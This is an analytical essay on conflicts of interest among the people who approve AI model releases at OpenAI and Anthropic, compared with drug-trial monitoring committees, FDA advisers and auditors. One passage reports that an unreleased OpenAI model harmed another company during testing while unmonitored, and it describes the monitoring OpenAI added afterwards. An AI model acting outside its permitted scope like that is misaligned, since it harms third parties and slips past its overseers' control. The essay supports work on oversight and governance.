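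The stock column is mostly blank, but that doesn't prove anything is wrong. Members of trial committees don't usually publish their shareholdings either, but the sponsor or, at NIAID, a public official is responsible for checking them. OpenAI or Anthropic might have an internal code that requires the same check for its reviewers, but neither company mentions one in its safety framework.

The pay column matters more for eligibility, because salary alone would disqualify every SAG member and the RSO under the trial test. A developer therefore couldn't meet the FDA's standard simply by asking them to sell their shares. Selling could still change how much a person gains from a particular release, but they still wouldn't qualify as independent.

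Holding the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to the standard for a monitoring committee would be unfair, because nobody expects a drug company's executives to be disinterested either. Comparing their advisers is more informative. A drug company's chief executive can get advice from people who don't work for the company and have seen all the data, while the two AI chief executives get theirs mainly from employees.

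### Whether a monitoring committee is the right comparison

A developer could reasonably object that a DMC is the wrong comparison. The FDA's 2024 draft also allows groups inside the sponsor, whose members can be employees, to review safety data if they are separate from the conduct of the trial. If an AI review body is this sort of internal safety team, it is normal for its members to be insiders.

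A data monitoring committee keeps interim results from the people running a clinical trial. AI safety tests involve no comparable secrecy, because the developer usually runs them itself and its engineers need the results to build safeguards. An internal team can also follow successive generations of models and learn which tests have misled the company before. An outside committee that met a few times a year would struggle to match that.

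Secrecy was one reason for independence, but an older one was the concern that reviewers would be too close to the work. The FDA's condition for internal teams addresses this by asking for someone separate from the project to review its safety data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly meets that condition. If the head of a team that trained a new model also sat on the SAG, OpenAI's framework would let that person help judge the model. Anthropic's policy would likewise permit an RSO who had helped to build the model, and Anthropic's chief executive cannot be meaningfully separate from the company's main product.

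OpenAI and Anthropic may well keep these roles apart in practice, and a written rule would be a small burden because it wouldn't require outside members or any change to anyone's pay. A large developer has thousands of employees, so it should be able to find reviewers who understand a model but didn't build it. Finding suitable reviewers is much harder for the sponsor of a rare-disease trial.

The incident at Hugging Face strengthens the case for the DMC comparison. A DMC works while a trial is still running because the product can hurt people before it goes on sale. Reviewers who concentrate on an AI model's release assume that most of the danger comes after it. Here, an unreleased model harmed another company during a test. OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

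OpenAI has since tightened its checks. Constantin reports that it now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its most capable models. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and adds about 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training. These measures take substantial computing and time, which suggests that insiders can act against the company's immediate commercial interest. But they came after a breach, and OpenAI's own staff had earlier judged monitoring unnecessary. A group with no part in the project might have made the same mistake, but it would have had less reason to trust the team's estimate of its own model.

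### Outside approval in December 2026

Even with an internal safety team, a drug company must persuade a regulator that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and the regulator's staff can examine the trial data themselves. If the company's employees have talked themselves into ignoring a side effect, the regulator could still notice it before the drug goes on general sale.

As of early December 2026, neither US federal law nor EU law requires a developer to obtain a regulator's approval before releasing a frontier AI model. According to GovAI, companies' own frameworks, such as Anthropic's, served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with the Californian and European rules. OpenAI publishes its procedures, documents its risk assessments for each model that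 the rules cover, and reports certain serious incidents to the authorities, but it still decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The European Commission has the strongest powers to intervene. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers could end a dangerous release, and the prospect of a fine may make developers more careful beforehand. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

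Outside organisations tested Astra, but OpenAI decided whether to release it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic is prepared to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who would assess its models from within the company. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company would accept broader measures to slow frontier development only if they applied to the whole industry. Embedded evaluators could make it harder for a company to overlook a problem, but they would not resemble a drug regulator unless they could block releases.

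Anthropic considers company self-review less than ideal. It writes in its policy that the best way to implement its safety recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Medicines regulators do something similar. Until such a body exists, Anthropic leaves the decision about its own models to the chief executive and the RSO in most cases.

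Developers have an advantage over drug companies because they can often change a product after launch. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model within hours. This makes prior approval less important for problems that build up slowly and can be detected by the developer. It helps much less if someone has already used the model to design a weapon, and a developer that lets people download a model can't recall every copy. For such harms, the internal review before release may be the last effective check, which is more responsibility than a drug company's internal safety team usually has.

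## How a shareholding bears on a release decision

A reviewer who owns shares in an AI developer loses money if a delay lowers the company's value or if a released model causes an accident that lowers it. Owning shares therefore gives the reviewer a financial reason to favour release when an accident seems unlikely or when most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, but not always. The amounts involved at Anthropic are now very large. Even a reviewer who sold every share would depend on the developer for a salary and a career.

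### How staff come to own shares

AI developers usually grant staff options or restricted stock units (RSUs). An option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. An RSU is a promise to give the employee a share, without payment, once the unit vests.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so developers sometimes arrange a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described one such plan in February. The sale closed in April, but employees offered too few shares to give some investors all they wanted, according to TenderOffer.co's *Anthropic Completes Tender Offer, But Employees Hold Onto Shares* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The employees who kept their shares did well, because Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each,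 which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

After a public offering, lock-up agreements limit when insiders can sell. Fore (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, 19 November, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. More shares become eligible for sale in batches over the following year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). For now, most employees can't reduce their stake by much.

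EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) gives the totals from the final prospectus. Staff held options on about 1.77 billion shares and about 1.03 billion restricted stock units (RSUs), an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. The prospectus doesn't show how the equity is distributed, so the average may not be close to what any employee holds. It also includes RSUs that had not yet vested and doesn't subtract taxes or the roughly $5.2 billion that employees would pay to exercise their options. At least 400 early hires have stakes worth $100 million or more, according to a CNBC estimate that Fore cites. By comparison, the chair of the committee that monitored VIGOR, a trial of the painkiller Vioxx, held about $73,000 of the manufacturer's shares.

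Anthropic's seven co-founders hold the largest stakes. *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (Novaknown, 2026) reports, from the prospectus and insider filings, that each sold about $280 million of stock in the offering and kept about 237 million shares. At the offer price, each remaining stake is worth about $19.7 billion. One of the seven, Dario Amodei, approves Anthropic's releases together with the RSO. *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) gives his salary as $1.4 million a year. The RSUs that Anthropic granted him in 2026 would be worth about $244 million at the offer price, and they vest quarterly over several years if he stays.

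Amodei's stake is public because officers and directors must report their trades to the US securities regulator. Other employees don't have to, so an RSO who was neither a corporate officer nor a director could buy or sell shares without the public knowing.

OpenAI has published much less about its staff's equity. Reuters reported in October 2025 that current and former employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. That December, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock pay for the year averaged about $1.5 million per employee. OpenAI also advertised that month for a head of preparedness to lead the technical work behind its *Preparedness Framework*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) lists a base salary of $550,000 and an unspecified amount of equity, although Tech Digest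 gives the salary as $555,000. The job includes setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards or a narrower release, so OpenAI was offering equity to the person whose work would feed most directly into its release decisions.

### What delay and accidents cost a shareholder

Suppose a reviewer holds $5 million of equity, about what Anthropic director Chris Liddell spent on shares in the offering. The other numbers here are invented. The reviewer must recommend either releasing a new model now or delaying it. A delay would cut the company's value by 2%. Releasing the model now carries a 1% chance of an accident that would halve that value.

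A delay costs the reviewer 2% of $5 million, or $100,000. Release brings a 1% chance of losing $2.5 million, an expected loss of $25,000. If the reviewer cared only about money, release would be better by $75,000.

The same calculation works for any holding. If E is the value of the equity, d the fraction of that value lost to delay, p the probability of an accident, and L the fraction lost in an accident, then delay costs the holder dE and release costs pLE on average. The holder's net financial incentive to release is therefore E(d − pL), which is positive when d is greater than pL. The two costs are equal when p = d/L, which here is 2% divided by 50%, or 4%.

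That break-even probability doesn't depend on the size of the holding. Someone with $5,000 of shares and someone with $5 billion would both profit from release if the probability is below 4% and from delay if it is above 4%. But the financial incentive is proportional to the holding. On the same assumptions, a person at NIAID's $5,000 limit gains $75 from release, someone with Anthropic's average holding of $43.9 million gains about $660,000, and a co-founder gains about $295 million.

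The calculation does not include harm to outsiders. If the model helped someone to kill 10,000 people, a shareholder would lose money only to the extent that courts, regulators, customers or investors made the company pay. The table keeps the holding at $5 million and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the illustration | Cost of delay | Expected accident loss | Net pull | Break-even probability |
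|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 towards release | 4% |
| The chance of an accident is 6% | $100,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 towards delay | 4% |
| Delay costs the company only 0.4% | $20,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 towards delay | 0.8% |
| An accident destroys the company | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 towards release | 2% |
| An accident costs the company only 10% | $100,000 | $5,000 | $95,000 towards release | 20% |

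The bottom row is the most worrying. If the company could escape most of the cost of an accident, a reviewer would profit from releasing a model with almost a one-in-five chance of causing one. The row above it shows that shares can make a reviewer only so cautious, because a share can't be worth less than nothing. An accident that bankrupts the company costs its owners the same whether it kills nobody or a million people. If delay costs 2%, any risk below 2% is financially worth taking, however terrible the accident.

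The sign also flips when delay costs little, which may well be true of a short delay. Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter was about $17 billion, according to Novaknown. Even if a postponed release cost it a whole month's sales, it would lose about $5.7 billion, or roughly 0.4% of $1.5 trillion. In practice it would lose less, because customers would keep paying for its older models. A 2% loss therefore seems too high for a delay of a few weeks, unless investors took the delay as evidence that the company was falling behind.

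They might do so if the pause were long. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Delaying the model meant for this work could hurt the company far more than the lost sales would.

Options can favour release even more than shares do. At Anthropic the average exercise price is only $2.91, so most of its options gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do. But a recent recruit might hold options with an exercise price of $80 when the shares trade at $83. Exercising one today would yield $3. If a delay took 2% off the share price, that would fall to $1.34, a loss of 55%. If an accident halved the share price, the recruit would lose the whole $3 but no more. The break-even probability would therefore be about 55% instead of 4%. This exaggerates the effect, since an option with years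 left to run is worth more than it would yield today, but holders of new options still have much less to lose in a crash than shareholders do.

All these sums are small compared with ordinary share price movements. Anthropic's stock fell 27% in four trading sessions, from an opening price of $111.50 to a close of $81.91 on 24 November. By 4 December it was about 45% above the offer price, Fortune reported. A person who held $5 million of shares at the opening price would have lost about $1.3 million by 24 November, though no release decision was at issue. A reviewer might never notice a $75,000 incentive amid swings this large, but a co-founder's $295 million is harder to dismiss.

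### When shares favour caution

A developer could fairly argue that the illustration understates how much its employees fear an accident. It treats a 1% chance of losing $2.5 million as equivalent to losing $25,000 for certain, and few people would see the two as equal if the shares were most of what they owned. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters less the richer someone is. Under a standard version of this assumption, called logarithmic utility, a reviewer whose entire wealth was in the company's shares would switch to favouring delay when the probability of an accident reached about 2.9%, rather than 4%. If the accident would destroy 90% of the company's value, the reviewer would switch at about 0.9%, rather than 2.2%. Lock-ups strengthen this effect because they stop employees from spreading their money across other investments.

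Slow vesting should also make shareholders more patient. Someone who can't sell for three years has little reason to care about a month's delay if the company will have caught up by then, but strong reason to care about an accident in the second year. Someone who plans to sell soon has more reason to care about the delay and less to care about a later accident. If only a quarter of the accident risk in the original illustration falls before the reviewer sells, the expected accident loss drops from $25,000 to $6,250, and the break-even probability rises from 4% to 16%. The most awkward time for a release decision may therefore be just before a sale. Anthropic's employees will be in that position when the 2026 results free another 35% of their stock.

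The founders' pledges could also weaken the pull towards release. Each of the seven has promised to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes, and the pledged shares are worth about $110 billion in total at the offer price. If a founder already thinks of that money as gone, the personal stake shrinks from $19.7 billion to about $3.9 billion. The pull in the illustration then falls from $295 million to $59 million, but the break-even probability stays at 4%.

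Founders may not think of the pledged money as gone. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports from the filing that the pledges are voluntary and revocable. A founder who fully intends to give may also want to give as much as possible, and could see a costly delay as taking money from a good cause. The financial incentive to release would then be as strong as it was without the pledge, and easier to justify.

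Giving the shares away wouldn't reduce the founders' control much either. Through a special share, they hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and each has a say in how to cast those votes as long as they keep at least 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the offering. The founders and employees own a great deal of equity and, by Mowshowitz's account, can together overrule the LTBT, whose trustees own none.

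Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some room to put safety ahead of profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This helps a director defend a costly pause, but an employee's shares would still fall as far as they would at an ordinary corporation.

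Some employees also care more about safety than about their shares. Fore reports that Anthropic has tried to favour recruits who are motivated by the work and not the money. The staff who declined to sell in the spring may have been showing commitment or may have expected the price to rise, and they ended up with larger stakes than if they had sold. A delay disclosed in Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence. EconoTimes reported that safeguards against the theft of the company's models had delayed frontier training by more than a month. People with billions of dollars at stake accepted that delay, though a shareholder with no interest in safety might have done the same, because a stolen model could ruin the company.

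### Salary, promotion and loyalty

If the reviewer in the illustration sold all $5 million of equity, the $75,000 incentive would disappear, but the reviewer would still work for the people who want to release the model.

The two ties are hard to separate when equity is unvested. Suppose the reviewer also has $3 million of unvested RSUs, and that opposing the release would raise the chance of losing the job by five percentage points. The expected loss is $150,000, twice the pull from the share price. Suppose the developer then replaces those RSUs with $3 million in cash, payable on the same dates if the reviewer is still employed. The share price no longer matters to the reviewer, but the expected loss remains $150,000 unless the reviewer can keep the money after being dismissed.

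Management can influence reviewers without dismissing anyone. OpenAI reassigned its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024, and two other executives, Lilian Weng and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, took over his duties. Weng later left the company, and Quiñonero Candela moved to lead recruiting. According to SiliconANGLE, preparedness had no dedicated permanent head by December 2025. There may have been good reasons for each move. But a reviewer who sees colleagues moved or leaving knows that management can change their job too, and may also be hoping for a promotion or a larger team.

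Loyalty is even harder to measure in money. When OpenAI's employees revolted over Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, they stood to lose a planned share sale that would have valued the company at about $86 billion. Many also admired Altman and didn't want the company to fall apart. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, and the employees themselves might not have known.

A reviewer can also favour release out of sincere belief. Some people join an AI developer because they think the world will be safer if a careful company stays ahead of careless ones. Someone with that view sees delay as dangerous, since it may hand the lead to a rival. The FDA would probably call this an intellectual conflict of interest, and selling shares would not remove it. The same attachment to the company can also favour caution, because an employee who is proud of its safety record has a reason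 to protect it.

### Staff who doubt that models are safe to release

Owning shares has not stopped AI developers' employees from objecting to releases. Many at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some of these insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models, which would presumably cost shareholders far more than 2%.

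Mills doesn't report whether these people own shares, and some of those who described the debates work outside the two companies. But equity is such a large part of pay at both that most of the employees with doubts probably hold some. The report appeared on 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. By then its employees could have sold at most a tenth of their stock, so any who wanted to protect the share price had a strong reason to keep quiet.

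This is good evidence that a shareholding doesn't stop people from voicing doubts, but weaker evidence about how they would decide on a release. Mills's sources spoke anonymously, which is much less risky for an employee than formally opposing a launch. Mills also doesn't identify any of them as members of a review body. A person might voice these doubts informally and still approve a model when the release date is close and colleagues have spent a year on it.

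Researchers and other employees also told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. One possible reason for this split, based on the illustration, is that a co-founder's financial stake in a release is thousands of times larger than most reviewers'. But executives may also honestly believe that p, the probability of an accident, is lower than their staff think, in which case they might favour release even if they owned no shares.

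Both companies dispute that they will simply press ahead. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security.

Some insiders would prefer to keep the most capable models inside the companies. A shareholder might accept this more easily than a complete halt, because the developer could still use a model to speed up its research or build other products. Keeping a model internal wouldn't remove the danger, as the breach at Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Reviewers' shares may therefore matter well before release, when the company is deciding whether to train a model and how far to let its own staff use it.

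## Does a financial stake change expert judgement?

A financial stake probably does change some experts' judgement, but this has been hard to prove. In the largest of several studies of experts who advise the FDA on new drugs, people whose only ties were to a drug's maker were more likely to vote for the drug. Other studies found no such pattern, and excluding everyone with a tie would rarely have changed a committee's recommendation. Experiments suggest that working for one side can shift a person's private opinion, whether or not they own shares. All of this evidence comes from medicine, accounting and company management, where the stakes were mostly much smaller than at AI developers.

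### The VIGOR trial

Merck ran the VIGOR trial to find out whether its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer gut injuries than naproxen, an older drug. Among the 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis in the trial, Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious gut injuries, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. But *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports heart attacks in about 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes in patients taking it than in those taking a placebo.

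VIGOR's five-member monitoring board could see the heart problems accumulating, and the gap between the two groups widened as the trial went on. At its last meeting, in December 1999, the board decided that the heart problems were not serious enough to stop the trial, but it asked Merck to analyse them as soon as possible. National Public Radio (NPR) investigated the board in June 2006, and *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR Trial* (2006) quotes NPR's report at length.

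The board later told NPR that it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks, naproxen was preventing them, or both. The trial had no placebo group, which could have settled the question. Curt Furberg of Wake Forest University objected that there was no evidence that naproxen protected the heart. Even if it did, patients on Vioxx were having more heart attacks than they would have had on naproxen. The board had to weigh that against fewer gut injuries on Vioxx. Several experts told NPR that, in retrospect, the trial should have ended early.

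Merck first replied that it wanted to wait to do the analysis, but the board's chair, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted on it. Merck then proposed to count only the heart problems reported at least a month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed. As a result, the published article left out three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients. But Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of similar drugs, told Pharm Exec that the board itself had chosen the cut-off date. At the time, Schnitzer was leading trials for a company that had recently signed a deal with Merck.

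When Weinblatt became chair, he and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck shares. Soon after accepting the cut-off date, he signed a contract worth up to $60,000 to sit on a Merck advisory board, at $5,000 a day for 12 days over two years. By then the monitoring board had held its last formal meeting, but some patients were still taking their drugs. Under the FDA's current advice, either tie would normally keep someone off a monitoring committee.

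Weinblatt told NPR that he had used his independent medical judgement throughout. He denied that the contract conflicted with his work as chair, because the board "had completed its task". This is a reasonable point, since the contract came after the board had decided to let the trial continue and could have influenced that decision only if he had already hoped for such work. It is less convincing as a defence of signing while patients were still in the trial, because new evidence of harm might have required the board to meet again.

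The case cannot show that the money mattered. Nobody can rerun the trial with a chair who owned no shares, and the other members saw the same data. Weinblatt also pressed Merck for an analysis that the company wanted to delay, which seems unlikely if he was simply protecting his investment. NPR found other possible sources of pressure. A Merck employee attended every meeting, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes, although a lawyer for Merck denied that this had stifled discussion. Another member, David Bjorkman, first told NPR that he had not spoken for Merck while on the board, then checked his records and found that he had.

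The ties certainly made the board's decision harder to trust. Ellenberg writes that they strengthened many people's belief, "fairly or unfairly", that the chair might have examined the safety data less rigorously, perhaps without realising it.

### Votes on FDA advisory committees

The FDA often asks an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts, whether it should approve a drug. Unlike data monitoring committees (DMCs), these panels advise the regulator and usually consider a product whose trials have finished. Their members declare financial ties, and public transcripts record their votes, so researchers can compare how members with and without a stake voted on the same evidence across hundreds of decisions.

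In 2005, a committee voted on whether three painkillers of the same class as Vioxx should stay on the market. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) reports that members who had taken consulting fees from at least one of the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the members with conflicts had not voted, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

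This meeting may not be typical, since it became well known partly because the difference was so large. Lurie and colleagues also examined every meeting of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. They counted only the ties that members had declared, which an official read out at the start of each meeting. These included investments, consulting, research grants and speaking fees. At least one member or voting consultant had a declared conflict at 73% of the 221 meetings, but only 1% of members' attendances led to a recusal.

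The researchers analysed votes at 76 meetings that had a yes-or-no question about a specific product. Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would not have reversed the result at any meeting. It would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Much of this imbalance could be due to arithmetic rather than bias. If 12 people vote unanimously for a drug and three of them have ties to drug companies, excluding those three cuts the margin from 12 votes to nine.

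Comparing individual votes avoids this problem. Members with any tie were 10% more likely than members without one to vote for the drug. The difference came from people with ties to the maker's competitors, who cast 36 votes in favour, compared with an estimate of about 30 if they had voted like their colleagues. Members with ties to the drug's own maker were, if anything, less likely to support it, but only 11 meetings were suitable for this comparison. The 95% confidence interval ran from 61% less likely to 39% more likely, so a substantial bias in either direction remains possible.

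The FDA drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. It counted a vote for a drug by someone with ties to a rival company as a vote against that person's financial interest. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any drug company may indicate a favourable attitude to the whole industry. If so, making members sell their shares would do little to change their votes, because the attitude would remain. They also point out that the FDA may have screened out people with the strongest ties to a drug's maker before the meetings.

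The FDA then paid for a larger study, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which added later meetings and the committees for medical devices and biological products, for a total of 172 votes. Members with ties to the maker were 15% less likely to support its product, with a confidence interval from 34% less likely to 10% more likely. Among votes that were not unanimous, excluding these members made the margin less favourable to the product at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18, about what one would expect by chance.

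Excluding everyone with any financial tie would have changed seven of 139 vote outcomes. Six of those changes created or broke an even split, and only one turned a recommendation in favour of a product into one against it.

The best evidence that stakes do matter came five years later. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 drug committee members between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors, two groups that the earlier studies had combined.

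Members with ties only to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. That would raise a 50% chance of supporting the drug to about 60%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The effect was by far the largest among members who had served on an advisory board for the maker alone. Their odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 83%.

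Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that members with an ownership interest only in a product's maker had greater odds of voting in the maker's favour, as did the maker's paid speakers. But members who received honoraria from both the maker and its competitors had lower odds than members without ties. According to AJMC, Pham-Kanter later described a rise in support from 50% to 85%, but that figure covered both advisory roles and ownership stakes, so it doesn't show that shares alone have so large an effect.

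These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to. Grouping people who have only one tie with people who have several would hide a bias confined to those with one. The size of the effect also depends on how popular the drug is. If 80% of members without ties would vote for it, odds 1.49 times as high imply only about 86% support, a relative increase of 7%. Ackerley and colleagues could not rule out an increase of that size.

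The cause of the difference is less clear. Drug companies presumably prefer advisers who already think well of their products, so a doctor on Merck's advisory board might have voted for Merck's drug even if Merck had paid them nothing. Doctors who work for several competing companies may be in demand because they know the disease, and may not favour any one company's drug. Pham-Kanter's results fit this explanation about as well as they fit the idea that payments influence votes.

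Two later studies cast more doubt on such an effect. One, *FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015), compared more than 5,700 votes with the FDA's eventual decisions and with stock market predictions. It found almost no evidence that conflicts of interest affected the votes. When the FDA approved a drug, members with conflicts were about 40% less likely than others to have opposed it. But the FDA hears a committee's advice before it decides, so its decision is not a fully independent test of whether the advice was right. The institute behind the study has its board review every report, and a Pfizer lawyer sat on that board.

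In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), Cooper and Golec found that the relationship between financial conflicts and votes depended on how they defined a conflict. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition, but significantly less likely under a broader one. Expertise predicted votes better than either measure of conflict. After Congress restricted members with conflicts in 2007, the committees' average expertise fell sharply. Cooper and Golec found that members then voted for approval more often, the opposite of what the law's supporters would have expected.

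*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviews 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022 and likewise describes the evidence on members' votes as mixed. The pattern was much clearer among members of the public who speak at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Much of this difference probably reflects whom the companies choose to help, since they can fly sympathetic patients and doctors to a meeting, as Lurie and colleagues observed on 47 occasions.

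### Auditors and self-serving bias

Researchers can't easily tell from voting records whether money influenced someone or they already agreed with the company. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which side each participant works for. Psychologists have used them to study self-serving bias, the tendency to believe the evidence supports the conclusion that suits you.

Much of this work concerns auditors, the accountants who check whether a company's published accounts are accurate. Investors rely on their findings, but the company hires and pays the auditors and can replace them. An AI developer has similar power over its internal reviewers.

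Moore, Bazerman and colleagues describe three experiments in *Auditor Independence, Conflict of Interest, and the Unconscious Intrusion of Bias*. In the first, professional auditors' judgements tended to favour their clients. The other two were designed to explore why, and their results suggest that a close relationship with the client may have an especially strong effect on what auditors privately believe.

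It matters whether a financial stake changes what experts believe or only what they say. The threat of a fine might deter an auditor from lying, for example by reporting that a company is worth $50 million to please the client while privately thinking it is worth $40 million. But a fine for dishonesty will not help if the auditor has come to believe the $50 million figure.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that participants' judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the real-world version of this process "moral seduction", in which professionals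 are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

An article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, as summarised by Management And Accounting Web, argues that this kind of bias needs very little ambiguity and that people cannot control their biases even when they try. *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein's testimony to the US securities regulator, dismissed better training and stronger sanctions as solutions and argued that the only solution was to eliminate the conflicts of interest.

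That goes further than the experiments can support. A participant spends a short time on a problem and faces no lasting consequences, whereas a real auditor who approves false accounts can face lawsuits and lose a career. Those risks might make auditors more careful than the experiments imply. But an auditor may also work with the same client for years, so loyalty has far longer to develop than in any experiment. The experiments are good evidence that affiliation can bias honest people, but they are a weak basis for estimating how large the bias is in practice.

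They also suggest that selling shares would not remove the bias, since participants favoured a company's side without owning any of it.

### Stock options and product recalls

Research on chief executives is more relevant to AI developers' staff, because it covers large equity grants over several years. Boards often use stock options to encourage chief executives to take risks. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) explains the usual reasoning, which is that chief executives may otherwise avoid worthwhile risks because a failure could cost them their job, income and reputation.

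Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015), in *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, asked whether this encouragement reduced safety. According to Public Citizen, they studied companies in two industries that the FDA regulates closely, each with sales and assets of at least $10 million. They calculated stock options as a share of each chief executive's total pay, averaged over two years, and checked whether the company later recalled a product.

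Companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more recalls. Raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%, according to the press account quoted in *Stock options* (2016). If that is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a 10% chance of a recall would rise to 13.5%. That difference would matter in a company that makes medicines, although most companies would still have no recall.

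The study does not prove that options caused the recalls. A company rushing out new products might both pay its chief executive in options and have more products go wrong. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale.

The link between options and recalls was weaker when the chief executive had founded the company or had led it for a long time. Anthropic's chief executive is a co-founder, so he may be less prone to this effect than a newly hired executive would be. The study did not cover restricted stock, whose owners lose money when the share price falls. Most Anthropic options now behave much like shares, so the findings probably apply best to recent recruits with newly granted options.

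### What carries over to AI reviewers

None of these studies included people who review AI models, so applying them to OpenAI or Anthropic requires some guesswork. The financial ties differ in size, duration and how directly a reviewer's judgement affects them. The table compares three of the groups, using the average across all staff for Anthropic.

| Group | Size of the stake | How long it lasts | Effect of one judgement |
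|---|---|---|---|
| Chair of the VIGOR board | $73,000 in shares, then a contract worth up to $60,000 | Two years for the contract | Could stop or continue a major trial, as one of five members |
| FDA committee members with shares in the maker | Mostly $50,000 or less | Members can sell when they like | One vote among about a dozen, and only advisory |
| Anthropic employees | $43.9 million on average | Years, because of vesting and limits on sales | Could delay a main product, if the employee is a reviewer |

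The average Anthropic employee's equity is worth about 600 times what Weinblatt and his wife held in Merck. It is also far above the holdings that researchers have studied on FDA committees. Ackerley and colleagues counted 49 investments in the maker of the product under review, and none was known to exceed $100,000. This reflects the FDA's rules, which in the early 2000s automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, in an affected company. By 2009 the agency would not normally grant a waiver to anyone whose conflicting interests exceeded $50,000.

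The weak results for FDA committees therefore offer no reassurance about stakes in the millions. A doctor who earns $300,000 a year might hardly notice a 5% loss on $20,000 of shares, which is $1,000. The same percentage loss on $43.9 million is about $2.2 million. The bias would not necessarily be 2,000 times as strong, and the auditing experiments suggest that people can become biased with little money at stake. But it would be odd to assume that a life-changing sum has no more influence than $1,000 does.

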